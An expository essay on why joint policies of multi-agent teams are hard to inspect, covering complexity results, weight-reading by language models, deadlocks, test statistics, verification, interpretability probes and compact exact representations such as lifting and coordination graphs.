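Complexity theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs. This conclusion needs no further assumption. Bernstein and colleagues think the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time (an exponential of an exponential).

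The tiling, once found, might still follow a pattern with a short description. A second proof by Liberatore helps address this possibility. If every world had a short optimal policy, you could decide whether a good policy exists by guessing a short one and checking its reward. The difficulty of this check differs from that in the other proofs. It belongs to a class called PP, which includes the problem of deciding whether at least half of all truth assignments satisfy a formula. PP probably contains problems that can't be solved in polynomial time, so checking even a short policy can be hard. Without a limit on the policy's length, deciding whether a good one exists is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Guessing followed by such checks is probably not powerful enough to solve every problem in PSPACE, so some worlds probably have no short optimal policy.

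Liberatore notes that the argument also works for other kinds of object. Applied to Bernstein's teams, it implies that if small circuits could always express optimal local policies, NEXP would be contained in PSPACE. Researchers have not ruled that out, but few expect it. If NEXP is not contained in PSPACE, some decentralized teams, even some with only two agents, have no optimal local policies that small circuits can express.

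Learning has a different measure, the number of samples. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action. The rewards are known, but the transition probabilities in use may differ somewhat from the simulator's, so each agent judges a policy by its worst case. Earlier guarantees for this setting grew with the number of joint actions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Wang's algorithm needs

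S · A* · H⁵ · D⁴ / ε⁴

samples. S is the number of states, A* is the number of actions of the agent with the most, H is the number of steps, and ε is the permitted error. D is at most H and shrinks as the uncertainty about the transitions grows. For twenty agents with five actions each, the factor for actions drops from about 9.5 × 10^13 to 5.

However, the new bound contains higher powers of the other quantities. With H = 10, D = 2 and ε = 0.1, it is lower than the earlier bound only if the number of joint actions divided by A* exceeds 80,000. If each agent has five actions, this ratio is 78,125 for eight agents and 390,625 for nine, so the new bound is lower only with nine or more agents.

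The learned policy also avoids a table of joint actions. During training, the agents practise in each state for many rounds, and the algorithm stores each agent's action probabilities for every round. To act, the team picks one of these rounds at random, and each agent draws its action from its probabilities for that round. The shared choice of round lets the team correlate its actions. For twenty agents with five actions each, each round takes 100 numbers.

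However, the team needs such a list for every joint state, and the bound still depends on S. If S counts the feature combinations of the rescue robots, a fourth robot multiplies the number of samples by 64. Wang's algorithm also finds only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by deciding in advance to ignore its instructions. This may not be the best result for the team. For example, if two robots earn 1 when both push left and 2 when both push right, "always push left" is an equilibrium, because a robot that changes sides alone gains nothing.

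All of these results still hold after OpenAI's refutation in October 2026 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. None of them assumes the hypothesis, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is still far from polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)).

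## Why a short program can still defeat inspection

Boggess and colleagues cite the exponential growth of joint policies as a reason to build a smaller representation for people to inspect. An obvious objection is that the trained team's network is already a smaller representation.

The objection gets stronger when agents share a network. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) describes a method that trains one policy for each of two building types. Training takes 27 minutes in total, and the same two policies then work for any group of 7 to 1,000 buildings. Even if each building had only two states, the joint table would grow from 128 rows to about 10^301, while the number of weights would stay the same.

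A shared network that also receives the agent's number needs a few extra weights. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the number takes up one input per agent and the first layer has 128 units, so the network grows linearly, by 128 weights for each new agent. In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026), the five agents need no extra weights because they share one language model and differ only in their written instructions.

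So exponential growth of the table cannot by itself make a policy opaque. Liberatore's policy of always tossing the first coin has a long table but is easy to understand. A policy defeats inspection only if inspectors also cannot learn what they want to know from its short form. Whether they can depends on how they inspect it.

### Reading rows and reading weights

Sometimes even the table is short. Boggess and colleagues recorded their three rescue robots, sorted the joint states by eighteen features, and found only 63 of the 262,144 possible combinations. A person reading one row a second would finish in about a minute. But there were also 577 transitions between these states, and the researchers consider a model with hundreds of states and transitions "too complex for humans to understand".

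They do not test that remark, but it is plausible. A row gives one step, and someone who wants to know how a rescue can go wrong has to follow chains of steps. The 63 states have about nine outgoing transitions each on average. If every state had exactly nine, there would be 9^7, or about 4.8 million, ways to continue for seven steps. (The 63 rows also merge many underlying states, so they are not the policy itself.)

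A network's weights determine every row, but computing one row takes a full pass through the network. With a thousand weights, that is roughly a thousand multiplications per step. People cannot do this fast enough to be useful, but language models can read very small networks surprisingly well.

In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave a mid-sized language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weights of networks that play a simple repeated game against one opponent. Each network has 1,218 weights and behaves like a small machine with a few internal states. One network copies the opponent's last move. The model had no tools and one attempt per question. In 62 of 66 replies, it wrote down a machine that matched the network on every sequence of opponent moves up to ten rounds. Shuffling and rescaling the hidden units made no measurable difference.

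The model did much worse at finding faults. Crayton changed a network's action in one internal state by altering two of its 1,218 weights. The model received the altered weights and a description of the opponents, and had to identify the round in which the network first goes wrong and propose a repair. It found the round in 5 of 18 replies and repaired the network in 4. Eighteen replies are a small sample, but this task is closer to a safety inspector's job than describing a working network is.

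Takehi and colleagues, whose 2026 blog post started this line of work, had more success with repairs. *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights* (2026) reports that their language model repaired a control network of 171,664 weights by changing 3.5 percent of them. Crayton notes that the model also received the network's score and a recording of a failed episode, so it did not have to find the fault from the weights alone. A replication with Claude, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), used game-playing networks of about 14,000 weights, among others. Claude could read structures it recognised, such as known controllers and the inputs a policy depends on. When asked what data a network had been trained on, it relied on prior expectations instead.

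It is therefore sometimes possible to read a network's weights, at least when there are about a thousand of them. But these tests of policy networks all involve a single player. A perfect reading of a network shared by twenty robots would give only the rule that each robot follows. The inspector would still have to work out what happens when all twenty follow it at once.

### A deadlock made of sensible rules

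Suppose some robots stand around a circular workbench, with one tool between each pair of neighbours. A job requires the two tools next to the robot. All the robots follow the same rule:

1. A robot that has a job but no tool takes the tool on its left as soon as it is free.
2. A robot that holds its left tool takes the one on its right as soon as it is free.
3. A robot that holds both does the job and puts both tools back.

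A robot without a job does nothing. If every robot gets a job at the same moment, each takes the tool on its left and waits for the tool on its right. A neighbour already holds that tool and is also waiting, so no robot ever moves again.

The team can deadlock only if every robot has a job. If even one has no job, it leaves its left tool on the bench, and the neighbour on that side can take it, do its own job and put two tools back. Then the next robot can finish, and so on around the bench until the whole team is done.

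Each line of the rule is reasonable, and none is an instruction to wait forever. The fault is not in any single robot either. If one robot took its right tool first, the deadlock would disappear, even if the others still followed the old rule. That robot would take its left tool last, so its left neighbour, which needs the same tool to finish, could never get stuck waiting for it.

Computer scientists know this as the dining philosophers problem, and it is easy to solve because the robots are identical and the bench is regular. The joint policy fits in three lines, but an inspector who only reads them will miss the deadlock. With twenty different rules and an irregular layout, there may be no such simple argument.

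### What a clean record of test runs shows

Instead of reading anything, the inspector could run the team many times and count failures. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

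p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.3 percent, because a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing a clean record.

The formula does not depend on the number of agents or joint states. Three thousand runs without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.1 percent whether the team has three agents or three hundred, so sampling avoids the exponential growth when the question is how often the team fails.

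Testing still runs into the exponential growth when the question is whether the team can ever fail. Suppose twenty robots share the workbench, and each has a job with probability one half at the start of a test run. The team deadlocks in one run out of 2^20, or about a million. A thousand test runs will almost certainly all succeed, and the bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate will be correct. But each added robot doubles the number of runs an inspector needs for a good chance of seeing the deadlock. With twenty robots, a 95 percent chance takes about three million runs.

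When the factory is busy and every robot starts with a job, the team deadlocks every time. The bound doesn't rule this out, because it covers only starting conditions drawn in the same way as those in the test. The runs must also be independent. If the team and its environment are deterministic, a thousand runs from the same starting point are identical and provide no more evidence than one.

Test results also depend on which agents are on the team. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), four agents trained together on a task in which each could see only the previous actions of its two neighbours. They did well by settling into simple conventions that made little use of their observations or memory. These conventions failed when the researchers replaced two of the agents with ones that followed fixed policies, a weakness that tests with the original team would not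 have revealed.

### Checking every joint state

A computer can check this by starting from every permitted initial state, following every possible transition and marking each joint state it reaches. In the workbench example, each robot can be in one of four situations: no job, a job but no tool, one tool, or both tools. Ten robots therefore have at most 4^10 joint states, or about a million, which a computer can check easily. Forty robots have up to about 10^24, which is too many to mark one by one.

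A cleverer method might avoid listing all the joint states, as a few sentences of argument did for the workbench, but complexity theory suggests that such a shortcut is unlikely in general. The relevant theorem is about finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, some of which count as accepting. It reads symbols one at a time, and a rule determines its next state from its current state and the symbol it reads.

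Each robot can be modeled as an automaton whose input symbols are events that all the robots can observe, such as one of them picking up a tool, and whose accepting state is "waiting". Deciding whether any sequence of events leaves all the robots waiting at once is then the intersection non-emptiness problem. Kozen proved in 1977 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, as *The Intersection Problem for Finite Monoids* (2017) recounts. *Coordinating "7 Billion Humans" is hard* (2024) applies the theorem to a computer game about coordinating many workers.

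The problem is in PSPACE because a search needs little memory. *PSPACE-completeness of the Hunters and Rabbit game* (2026) notes that a set of automata may have exponentially many combined states, but each takes little space to write down. A program can store just the current combined state and a step counter, though it may run for exponentially long.

We can show that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE by building one automaton for each bit of a computer with 1,000 bits of memory. Each automaton has three states: 0, 1 and "error". Each symbol it reads is an entry in a log of a computation, such as "at this point in the program, bit 17 was 0". Automaton 17 ignores entries about other bits. When an entry concerns bit 17, it checks the entry against its stored value and then changes that value as the program requires. One more automaton checks that the program's steps come in the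 right order and that the final answer is "yes". All 1,001 automata accept a log only if it correctly records a computation that ends in "yes". A method that quickly tells whether such a log exists could therefore quickly predict the outcome of any computation with limited memory.

Each of the three-state automata is easy to understand on its own, but together they reproduce the computer's behavior. Simplifying the automata further does not help much. *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes* (2021) shows that the problem stays PSPACE-complete for several very restricted kinds of automaton with only two symbols. According to *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (2010), it also stays hard if all the automata but one accept in every state. This case corresponds to asking whether one particular robot can get stuck.

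Programs that verify safety rules often combine automata in this way, and they can be made faster. *Intersecting Dense Automata* (2026), for instance, gives constructions with fewer transitions than the standard one. Kozen's theorem is also about the worst case, so a program may well be able to check a particular team.

In a trained team, each robot's rule is a network, and even one network can be hard to check. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any observation within a given range makes the network's output fall in a forbidden region, even for networks with one layer. Unless P equals NP, no method can decide this in polynomial time for all such networks.

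Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that the number of steps matters more than the width of the network. They study networks with at most four units in any layer and feed the output back in as the next input, much as a robot's action leads to its next observation. The question is whether the network can reach a forbidden region from some permitted starting point:

| Time limit | Difficulty |
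|---|---|
| One step | NP-complete |
| T steps, with T written as T tally marks | NP-complete |
| T steps, with T written in digits | NEXP-complete |
| None | No algorithm can answer it in all cases |

How T is written matters because theorists measure running time against the length of the input. One million takes seven digits but a million tally marks, so an input that gives T in digits can be short even when the run is very long. As with Dec-POMDPs, NEXP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method without relying on any unproved assumption.

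The proof stores the whole memory of a computer in the digits of a few numbers, so it needs numbers with unlimited digits. Real networks round their numbers, so they have finitely many states and an exhaustive search would eventually end. But rounding does not make the problem easy. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that checking these rounded networks is PSPACE-hard when the safety rule refers to individual bits.

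### Looking inside trained networks

An inspector may want to know what drives the team's behaviour without needing a guarantee. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* for studying the trained networks themselves. They use "direct interpretability" to mean explaining a network after training, without changing its design or extracting a simpler model from it. This is broader than reading weights, because it includes measuring the network's internal activity and experimenting on it.

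Poupart and colleagues argue that models designed to be readable often perform worse, miss behaviour that emerges from interaction, and become harder to build as agents are added. Tools that work on trained networks avoid these problems. They suggest using such tools to group agents with similar roles, decode messages that agents have learned to send, and steer swarms. Their paper contains no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has a correct explanation to compare the results with and that some convincing explanations have turned out to be illusions.

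Many experiments begin with a probe, a simple model that learns to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with memory to make soup in the game Overcooked. Its partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. The agent could assign its partner either task, but its input did not include the partner's speeds.

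Probes recovered those speeds from the agent's memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game and became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner. When Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a version of the agent that could not assign tasks, the probes recovered much less. The agent seems to have stored information about its partner mainly when it could use that information.

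A failed probe is harder to interpret. *SkyNet* (2026) reports results from probing card-playing agents, using 44,179 decisions from 150 games. In the standard agent, the probes predicted the values of face-down cards no better than guessing the average. In a version with extra training on beliefs about the game, they explained about 8 percent of the variation in the agent's own hidden cards and 17 percent for the opponent's. The standard agent may have discarded this information or stored it in a form that such simple probes cannot detect.

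A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) therefore also tests whether changing the network's internal activity changes its behaviour.

*Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2025) studies a simulated swarm. Each forager gathers food for itself, but all of them run the same network, which has 40 hidden units and about 3,000 parameters. Two of the units tracked how much food a forager had stored. The researchers held these two units at the value for low reserves, without changing the forager's actual reserves, and measured how long it took to reach a stationary neighbour.

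| Stored food | Steps with the units free | Steps with the units held at "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,411 | 86 |
| 25 | 3,192 | 507 |
| 30 | 8,476 | 627 |
| 35 | more than 10,000 | 709 |

This is good evidence that the two units influence when foragers gather. But Chaturvedi and colleagues report that the size of the effect varies between training runs, so another swarm trained in the same way would need its own analysis. The test also used only one moving forager.

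Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, worked with a team of eight simulated quadrotors that share a navigation policy. To prevent collisions, an earlier paper, *Latent Activation Editing* (2025), had replaced internal activity that signalled danger. Das and colleagues wanted to add new behaviour, such as flying in a square formation. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the policy's internal activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then picked the features that correlated with the formation's shape and trained a small controller to adjust them during flight.

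Across 1,000 simulated environments, having a controller adjust the features reduced the average deviation from the square, from 28 percent to 8.6 percent, while the share of collision-free episodes fell only from 99.5 to 98.5 percent. When the controller adjusted all 30 internal values directly, the deviation rose to about 80 percent and a third of the episodes had collisions. The features therefore give useful control over how the team moves, but they do not explain the policy. The controller is itself a trained network that somebody would have to inspect, and Das and colleagues offer no formal safety guarantee.

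Researchers can also study how an agent responds to its surroundings without examining the network's internals. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) places a virtual agent, invisible to the real ones, at many positions in a simulated swarm and records the network's output at each one. This maps the policy's responses at one moment and helps explain how local decisions produce the swarm's patterns, but the real agents stay fixed while the map is made. A map of 100 by 100 positions takes 10,000 queries. Also moving one real agent through the same positions would take 100 million, and each further agent would multiply that number by 10,000.

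## Exact short forms from symmetry and limited interaction

The deadlock at the workbench took only a few sentences to analyse because the robots are identical and each shares tools with just two neighbours. Both properties can shorten descriptions of other systems too. If agents are interchangeable, a description can give the number of agents that do something without naming them. If each agent affects only a few others, small tables covering a few agents each can replace one huge table. These short forms can be exact, but only if the problem really has the property they rely on.

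### Counting interchangeable agents

In an example from Karabulut and Braun, twelve agents choose between two actions. Think of them as twelve pumps that fill one tank, each of which can run or rest, and suppose that only the number of running pumps matters. Eight pumps can run while four rest in

12! / (8! × 4!) = 495

ways, all with the same outcome. A reward table then needs one entry for "eight run, four rest" where it would otherwise have 495. In total, the 4,096 joint actions shrink to thirteen cases, from no running pumps to twelve. A list of such counts is a histogram. Twenty agents with five actions each have about 9.5 × 10^13 joint actions but only 10,626 histograms.

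Researchers call this technique lifting. It comes from probabilistic inference, and Braun, Gehrke and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting in multi-agent systems under uncertainty*, applied it to Dec-POMDPs. It rests on two assumptions about each group of agents:

- All the agents in the group have the same possible actions and observations.
- Swapping two agents' actions never changes the reward or the probabilities of the next states, and swapping their observations never changes how likely those observations are.

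The second assumption requires more than identical hardware. In the rescue example, even if the two ground robots are the same model, one may be next to the victim while the other is across the grid. If they then swap "rescue" and "move", the rescue fails. These robots are not interchangeable in the required sense because the joint state records which robot is where. Pumps on a shared tank are interchangeable as long as the state contains only the water level.

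### Counting policies

Lifting shrinks the model, but the version by Braun and colleagues greatly increased the number of possible policies. It counted actions and observations in the policy as well as in the model, so a policy assigned the group a histogram of actions for every histogram of observations.

Suppose each pump has a noisy gauge that reads "low" or "high", and the team acts twice. The group's policy needs one action histogram for the first step and one for each of the thirteen possible observation histograms at the second. Each of these fourteen entries can be any of thirteen action histograms, which gives 13^14, or about 3.9 × 10^15, policies. This is more than 50,000 times the 8^12, or about 69 billion, joint policies calculated earlier without histograms. In the general formula, the number of agents appears in both the base and the exponent. The policies are also odd for a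 decentralized team, because they prescribe a response to "seven gauges read low", which no single pump can observe.

Karabulut and Braun keep the histograms in the model but leave them out of the local policies. A pump's policy again maps its own readings to its actions, so there are eight local policies for two steps. They then write a joint policy as the number of pumps that follow each local policy. This gives a list of eight numbers that add up to twelve, such as nine pumps on the first policy and three on the fifth.

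To count these lists, draw twelve stars in a row and insert seven dividers, which split the stars into eight groups. The row has nineteen symbols, and the positions of the dividers determine the list, so the number of lists is

19! / (7! × 12!) = 50,388.

Karabulut and Braun prove that the best of these histograms earns exactly the same expected reward as the best of the 69 billion joint policies. A histogram leaves out which pump follows which policy. This doesn't affect the reward, but anyone who wants to know what pump 4 does also needs the assignment of policies to pumps.

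The shorter form is also easier to read. The eight local policies take up 24 rows, three for each policy, and eight counts record how many pumps use each one. The description stays this size whether there are 12 pumps or 12,000, and it allows the pumps to behave differently from one another.

The number of histograms grows polynomially with the number of agents only if the numbers of groups, actions, observations and steps stay fixed. If every agent forms its own group, counting gives no reduction. Adding a third step gives each pump 2^7 = 128 local policies and raises the number of histograms for twelve pumps from 50,388 to about 7 × 10^16.

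Small teams gain very little from counting how many agents use each local policy. In Dec-Tiger with two agents and two steps, each agent has 27 local policies, and counting reduces the 729 joint policies to 378. Two agents can be ordered in only two ways, so counting can at most halve the number. Counting actions and observations instead would raise it to 1,296. Karabulut and Braun conclude that counting is worthwhile only if the team is large, or at least larger than the number of local policies.

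### Coordination graphs

Limited interaction can shorten a description even if no two agents are alike. In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr write the value of a joint action as a sum of terms, each depending on the actions of a few agents. A coordination graph shows this structure, with a node for every agent and an edge between any two agents that appear in the same term.

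For example, suppose four robots stand in a line with a heavy crate in each of the three gaps. Each robot faces left or right, and a crate moves only if the robots on both sides face it. Moving the first crate is worth 5, the second 8 and the third 4. The graph is a chain because each term involves two neighbouring robots.

There are sixteen joint actions. Variable elimination finds the best one without listing them, by dealing with one robot at a time:

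1. Robot 4 can affect only the third crate. If robot 3 faces right, robot 4 should face left, which adds 4. If robot 3 faces left, robot 4 can add nothing.
2. If robot 2 faces right, robot 3 should face left and move the second crate, for 8. If robot 2 faces left, robot 3 should face right and move the third crate with robot 4, for 4.
3. If robot 1 faces right, robot 2 can face left, for 5 + 4 = 9, or right, for 8, so it should face left. If robot 1 faces left, robot 2 should face right, for 8.
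4. Robot 1 should therefore face right, for 9.

Reading the steps backwards gives the joint action (right, left, right, left), which moves the first and third crates. A team that went for the most valuable crate would get 8.

The reduction is small with only four robots, but for a chain of twenty agents with five actions each, the method evaluates 19 × 25 + 5 = 480 combinations, compared with 9.5 × 10^13 joint actions. Guestrin and colleagues use a ring of four agents as their example. Removing an agent from a ring takes more evaluations because its best action depends on two neighbours, and the removal links those neighbours to each other. With five actions per agent, the ring takes 280 evaluations, compared with 625 joint actions.

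The computation required grows exponentially with the graph's induced width, which is the largest number of remaining agents that any agent is linked to when it is eliminated. The width is one for the chain and two for the ring. If every agent interacts with every other, the width is one less than the number of agents, and elimination saves no computation.

The width also depends on the order of elimination, as *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) points out. If one agent is linked to nineteen others that have no links among themselves, removing the outer agents first again takes 480 evaluations. Removing the central agent first requires finding its best action for every combination of the others' actions, which takes 5^20 evaluations. Finding the best order is NP-complete, according to *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming* (2015), although rules of thumb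 work well in practice.

### Looking further ahead

The crates involve a single decision. Over many steps, each term also has to include future rewards. In a factored MDP, the next value of each state variable depends on only a few current variables and actions, but Koller and Parr (2000) point out in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* that the long-run value of a state usually does not split up in the same way. If one variable affects a second, and the second affects a third a step later, the long-run value eventually depends on every variable that influences the reward, even indirectly. The Arthur–Merlin worlds of Allender and colleagues have local rules of this kind, so local rules cannot guarantee that a good policy has a short description.

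Guestrin and colleagues therefore approximate the value by a weighted sum of functions that each depend on a few variables. They calculate the weights with a linear program, a type of optimization problem. The full program has one constraint for every combination of a state and a joint action, but variable elimination compresses these constraints too. When the team acts, each agent observes the variables that appear in its own terms, and the agents find the joint action by passing messages along the graph.

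The result is an exact short form of an approximate solution. The team takes the best joint action under the approximate values, but in general nothing guarantees that these values are close to the true ones. The agents also need to communicate at every step, which many decentralized teams cannot do. An inspector has to run the elimination to find out what such a team does in a given state, because the policy is stored as values.

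Koller and Parr derive a policy that is easier to read, in the form of a decision list. Suppose five machines stand in a row, each working or broken, and each machine's next condition depends on its own current condition and that of the machine before it. A mechanic can repair one machine at a time. If the approximate value function is a sum with one term per machine, the advantage of repairing machine 2 over doing nothing depends only on machines 1 and 2. The policy can then be written as a list of rules such as "if machine 1 works and machine 2 is broken, repair machine 2 (advantage 6)", sorted by decreasing advantage. The mechanic follows the first rule that applies.

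The first machine needs two lines and each of the others needs four. For five machines, the list has 18 lines (19 with a line for doing nothing) and the policy table has 32 rows. For twenty machines, the list has 78 lines and the table has more than a million rows.

Koller and Parr also show how to bound the loss from the approximation. Let ε be the largest gap, in any state, between the approximate value and the value calculated by looking one step ahead. Let γ be the number by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. The policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 4. Variable elimination finds ε without going through all the states.

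Even a short list can be difficult to understand. Line 60 applies only in states that match none of the first 59 lines, so nobody can interpret it without reading those lines too. Koller and Parr note that counting the states in which a given line applies is #P-complete in general, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Counting is easy for machines in a row, because the conditions link only neighbours.

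The list also works better for one mechanic than for a team, because each joint action of a team needs its own lines and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of mechanics. Koller and Parr left simultaneous actions to future work and addressed them in their later paper with Guestrin.

### Independent agents

The methods so far shorten the description of a problem or of a centrally coordinated policy. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) examines when agents that cannot communicate can do without long memories. In its main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Neither can see the other, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is.

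The example satisfies three conditions:

- **Independent transitions.** Where a robot ends up depends only on its own position and action. Two robots pushing the same obstacle from opposite sides would violate this.
- **Independent observations.** What a robot observes depends only on its own position and action. If one robot could light up the other's surroundings with a torch, this would no longer hold.
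- **Joint full observability.** The robots' observations together determine the complete state. Hidden terrain that affects their movements would break this condition.

Goldman and Zilberstein prove that under all three conditions each robot knows its own position with certainty, and that an optimal local policy needs only this position and the time. The robot's earlier positions are irrelevant because they contain no information about where the other robot has gone. The time matters because the task has a fixed length.

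On a grid of six by six cells with twenty steps, such a policy has 36 × 20 = 720 rows. A table with a row for every sequence of observations could have about 4 × 10^29. Stronger assumptions also make the best joint policy easier to find:

| Assumptions | What an optimal local policy uses | Finding the best joint policy |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | The agent's whole history of observations | NEXP-complete |
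| All three | Its own current state and the time | NP-complete |
| All three, one shared goal, equal action costs and no exchange of information | Its own current state and the time | Polynomial time |

In the last case, suppose the robots can meet only at the lander that brought them. Each robot can then plan its own quickest route and ignore the other. With several possible meeting points, the same approach works only if changing destination on the way never helps a robot, but it might help after a run of failed moves.

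All three conditions seem to be necessary. Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture, without proof, that agents need their whole history if the observations are dependent or together leave part of the state hidden.

Independence also makes checking easier, which matters more to an inspector than shorter tables. If each robot follows a policy of this kind from a fixed starting position, the robots' movements are statistically independent. A joint state can therefore occur at step 12 exactly when each robot can reach its own part of that state at that step. A program can check whether forty robots can all be waiting at once by examining them one by one, without an exponential search. This method does not work for the workbench, because one robot can take a tool that another needs.

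These theorems show that a short optimal policy exists, but they do not guarantee that training will find it. A network with memory may react to its history even when that history is irrelevant, and then the 720 rows do not fully describe what it does.

### What separate choices cannot do

Agents that choose separately cannot coordinate random actions, as with the two robots that each toss a coin to pick a side of the box. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of this problem with any number of agents. The team gets a reward of 1 if exactly one of its N agents acts, and 0 otherwise. One optimal joint policy picks an agent at random, each with probability 1/N, and has only that agent act.

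No set of independent choices reproduces this policy. The closest match, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is for every agent to act with probability 1/N. The probability that exactly one of them acts is then

N × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1),

which is 50 percent for two agents, 41 percent for five and about 37 percent for very large teams. The theorem in the paper puts the divergence at log N or more. That is too high for more than two agents, because the proof itself gives (N − 1) log(N/(N − 1)), which stays below 1 however large the team is. Either way the gap is real.

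But the team need not lose any reward. If agent 3 always acts and the others never do, the agents choose independently and succeed every time. However, they cannot share out the work at random and still always succeed, which might matter if acting wears a robot down or if an opponent is watching.

The same caution applies to another of the paper's examples, in which exactly two of five drones must climb to relay messages. If each drone independently climbs with the same probability, the team succeeds at most 34.56 percent of the time. This limit comes from giving all five drones the same probability, although Gupta and colleagues attribute it to independence. If the drones are numbered, the rule "drones 1 and 2 climb" always succeeds. The limit would apply to identical drones that share one network, receive the same observations and have no identifying numbers.

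A fixed rule does not help if the right choice depends on private information. In one experiment, each of six agents sees its own random number, which could represent its battery level, and the two agents with the highest numbers should act. A fixed pair is correct one time in fifteen. If each agent acts when its number is in the top third of the range, the team succeeds 32.9 percent of the time. Gupta and colleagues tested existing learning methods, which succeeded between 23 and 45 percent of the time, and their own method, which succeeded 95.7 percent of the time.

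It does so by giving up separate local policies. Before choosing, each agent receives a learned summary of every agent's available actions, computed from all of their observations, so its choice may depend on what all the others observe. The network can remain small, but a table of one agent's policy would need a row for every joint observation, which brings back the exponential growth that separate tables had removed.

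Gupta and colleagues also show that a coordination graph with terms for pairs of agents cannot express every reward. Suppose three agents earn 1 if an even number of them act, and 0 otherwise. The rewards of the four joint actions with an even number of active agents total 4, and those of the four with an odd number total 0, so the difference is 4. For any sum of terms that each involve at most two agents, this difference would be 0, because each term ignores at least one agent, and changing that agent's action turns an even case into an odd one without changing the term's value. Someone who examined the agents only in pairs would therefore miss the rule.

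Yet this reward depends only on how many agents act, so a table of counts is enough, with 101 entries for a hundred agents. A coordination graph describes the line of crates compactly, but counting how many robots face left is not enough there, because it matters which ones do. A team may therefore have a short exact description of one kind but not the other.

### Choosing one agent at a time

In *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025) present a learning method in which a central controller, called the supervisor, assigns actions to the agents one at a time. The environment advances only when every agent has an action. With six agents and five actions each, the supervisor chooses from five options for each agent, whereas a controller that chose whole joint actions would choose from 15,625.

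To do this, the supervisor has to keep track of the actions it has already assigned, and these become part of the state. By the paper's formula, each original state turns into

1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5⁶ = 19,531

states. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia say openly that their method shifts the explosion from the actions to the states. They consider this a good trade because deep reinforcement learning copes better with many states than with many actions. A network can often carry over what it has learned in one state to similar ones.

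The trade does not make the policy easier to read. A deterministic supervisor makes six decisions for each original state, and these are the same six entries found in one row of the joint table. A stochastic supervisor needs as many free probabilities as a direct list of joint actions, as with the three rescue robots.

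## Experiments that summarise a team from recorded runs

A joint policy has an exact short form only if the agents are interchangeable or their interaction is limited, and many trained teams meet neither condition. But anyone can record such a team in action and summarise the recording. Boggess, Kraus and Feng have developed three methods for doing this, which usually produce charts and sentences within seconds. A recording captures only a sample of the team's behaviour, so a summary can fit the recording and still be wrong about the policy.

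### From recorded steps to a chart

The 2022 method by Boggess and colleagues starts with a trained team and a list of feature predicates that the user has chosen. It has five steps:

1. Let the team act, and record each step as a joint state, a joint action and the next joint state.
2. Replace each joint state with the values of its features. All joint states with the same values become one abstract state.
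3. Count the transitions between abstract states. If the team leaves an abstract state 40 times, and 30 of those times it takes the same joint action and arrives in the same next state, that transition gets a probability of 0.75.
4. Find the most probable path from the initial state to a goal state, in which all tasks are complete.
5. Follow this path and note who completes which task. The result is a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each moment at which somebody completes a task.

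The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the smallest sum of lengths, so the researchers give each transition with probability p the length −log p. A path of two transitions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has a total length of 0.92, and a path of three transitions with probability 0.9 each has a total length of 0.32. The algorithm selects the second path, whose probability is 0.73, compared with 0.4 for the first.

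In the rescue example, the path has eight states, and its chart can be read in a few seconds. It shows the aerial robot and the second ground robot rescuing the victim, then the two ground robots removing the obstacle, and finally the aerial robot putting out the fire.

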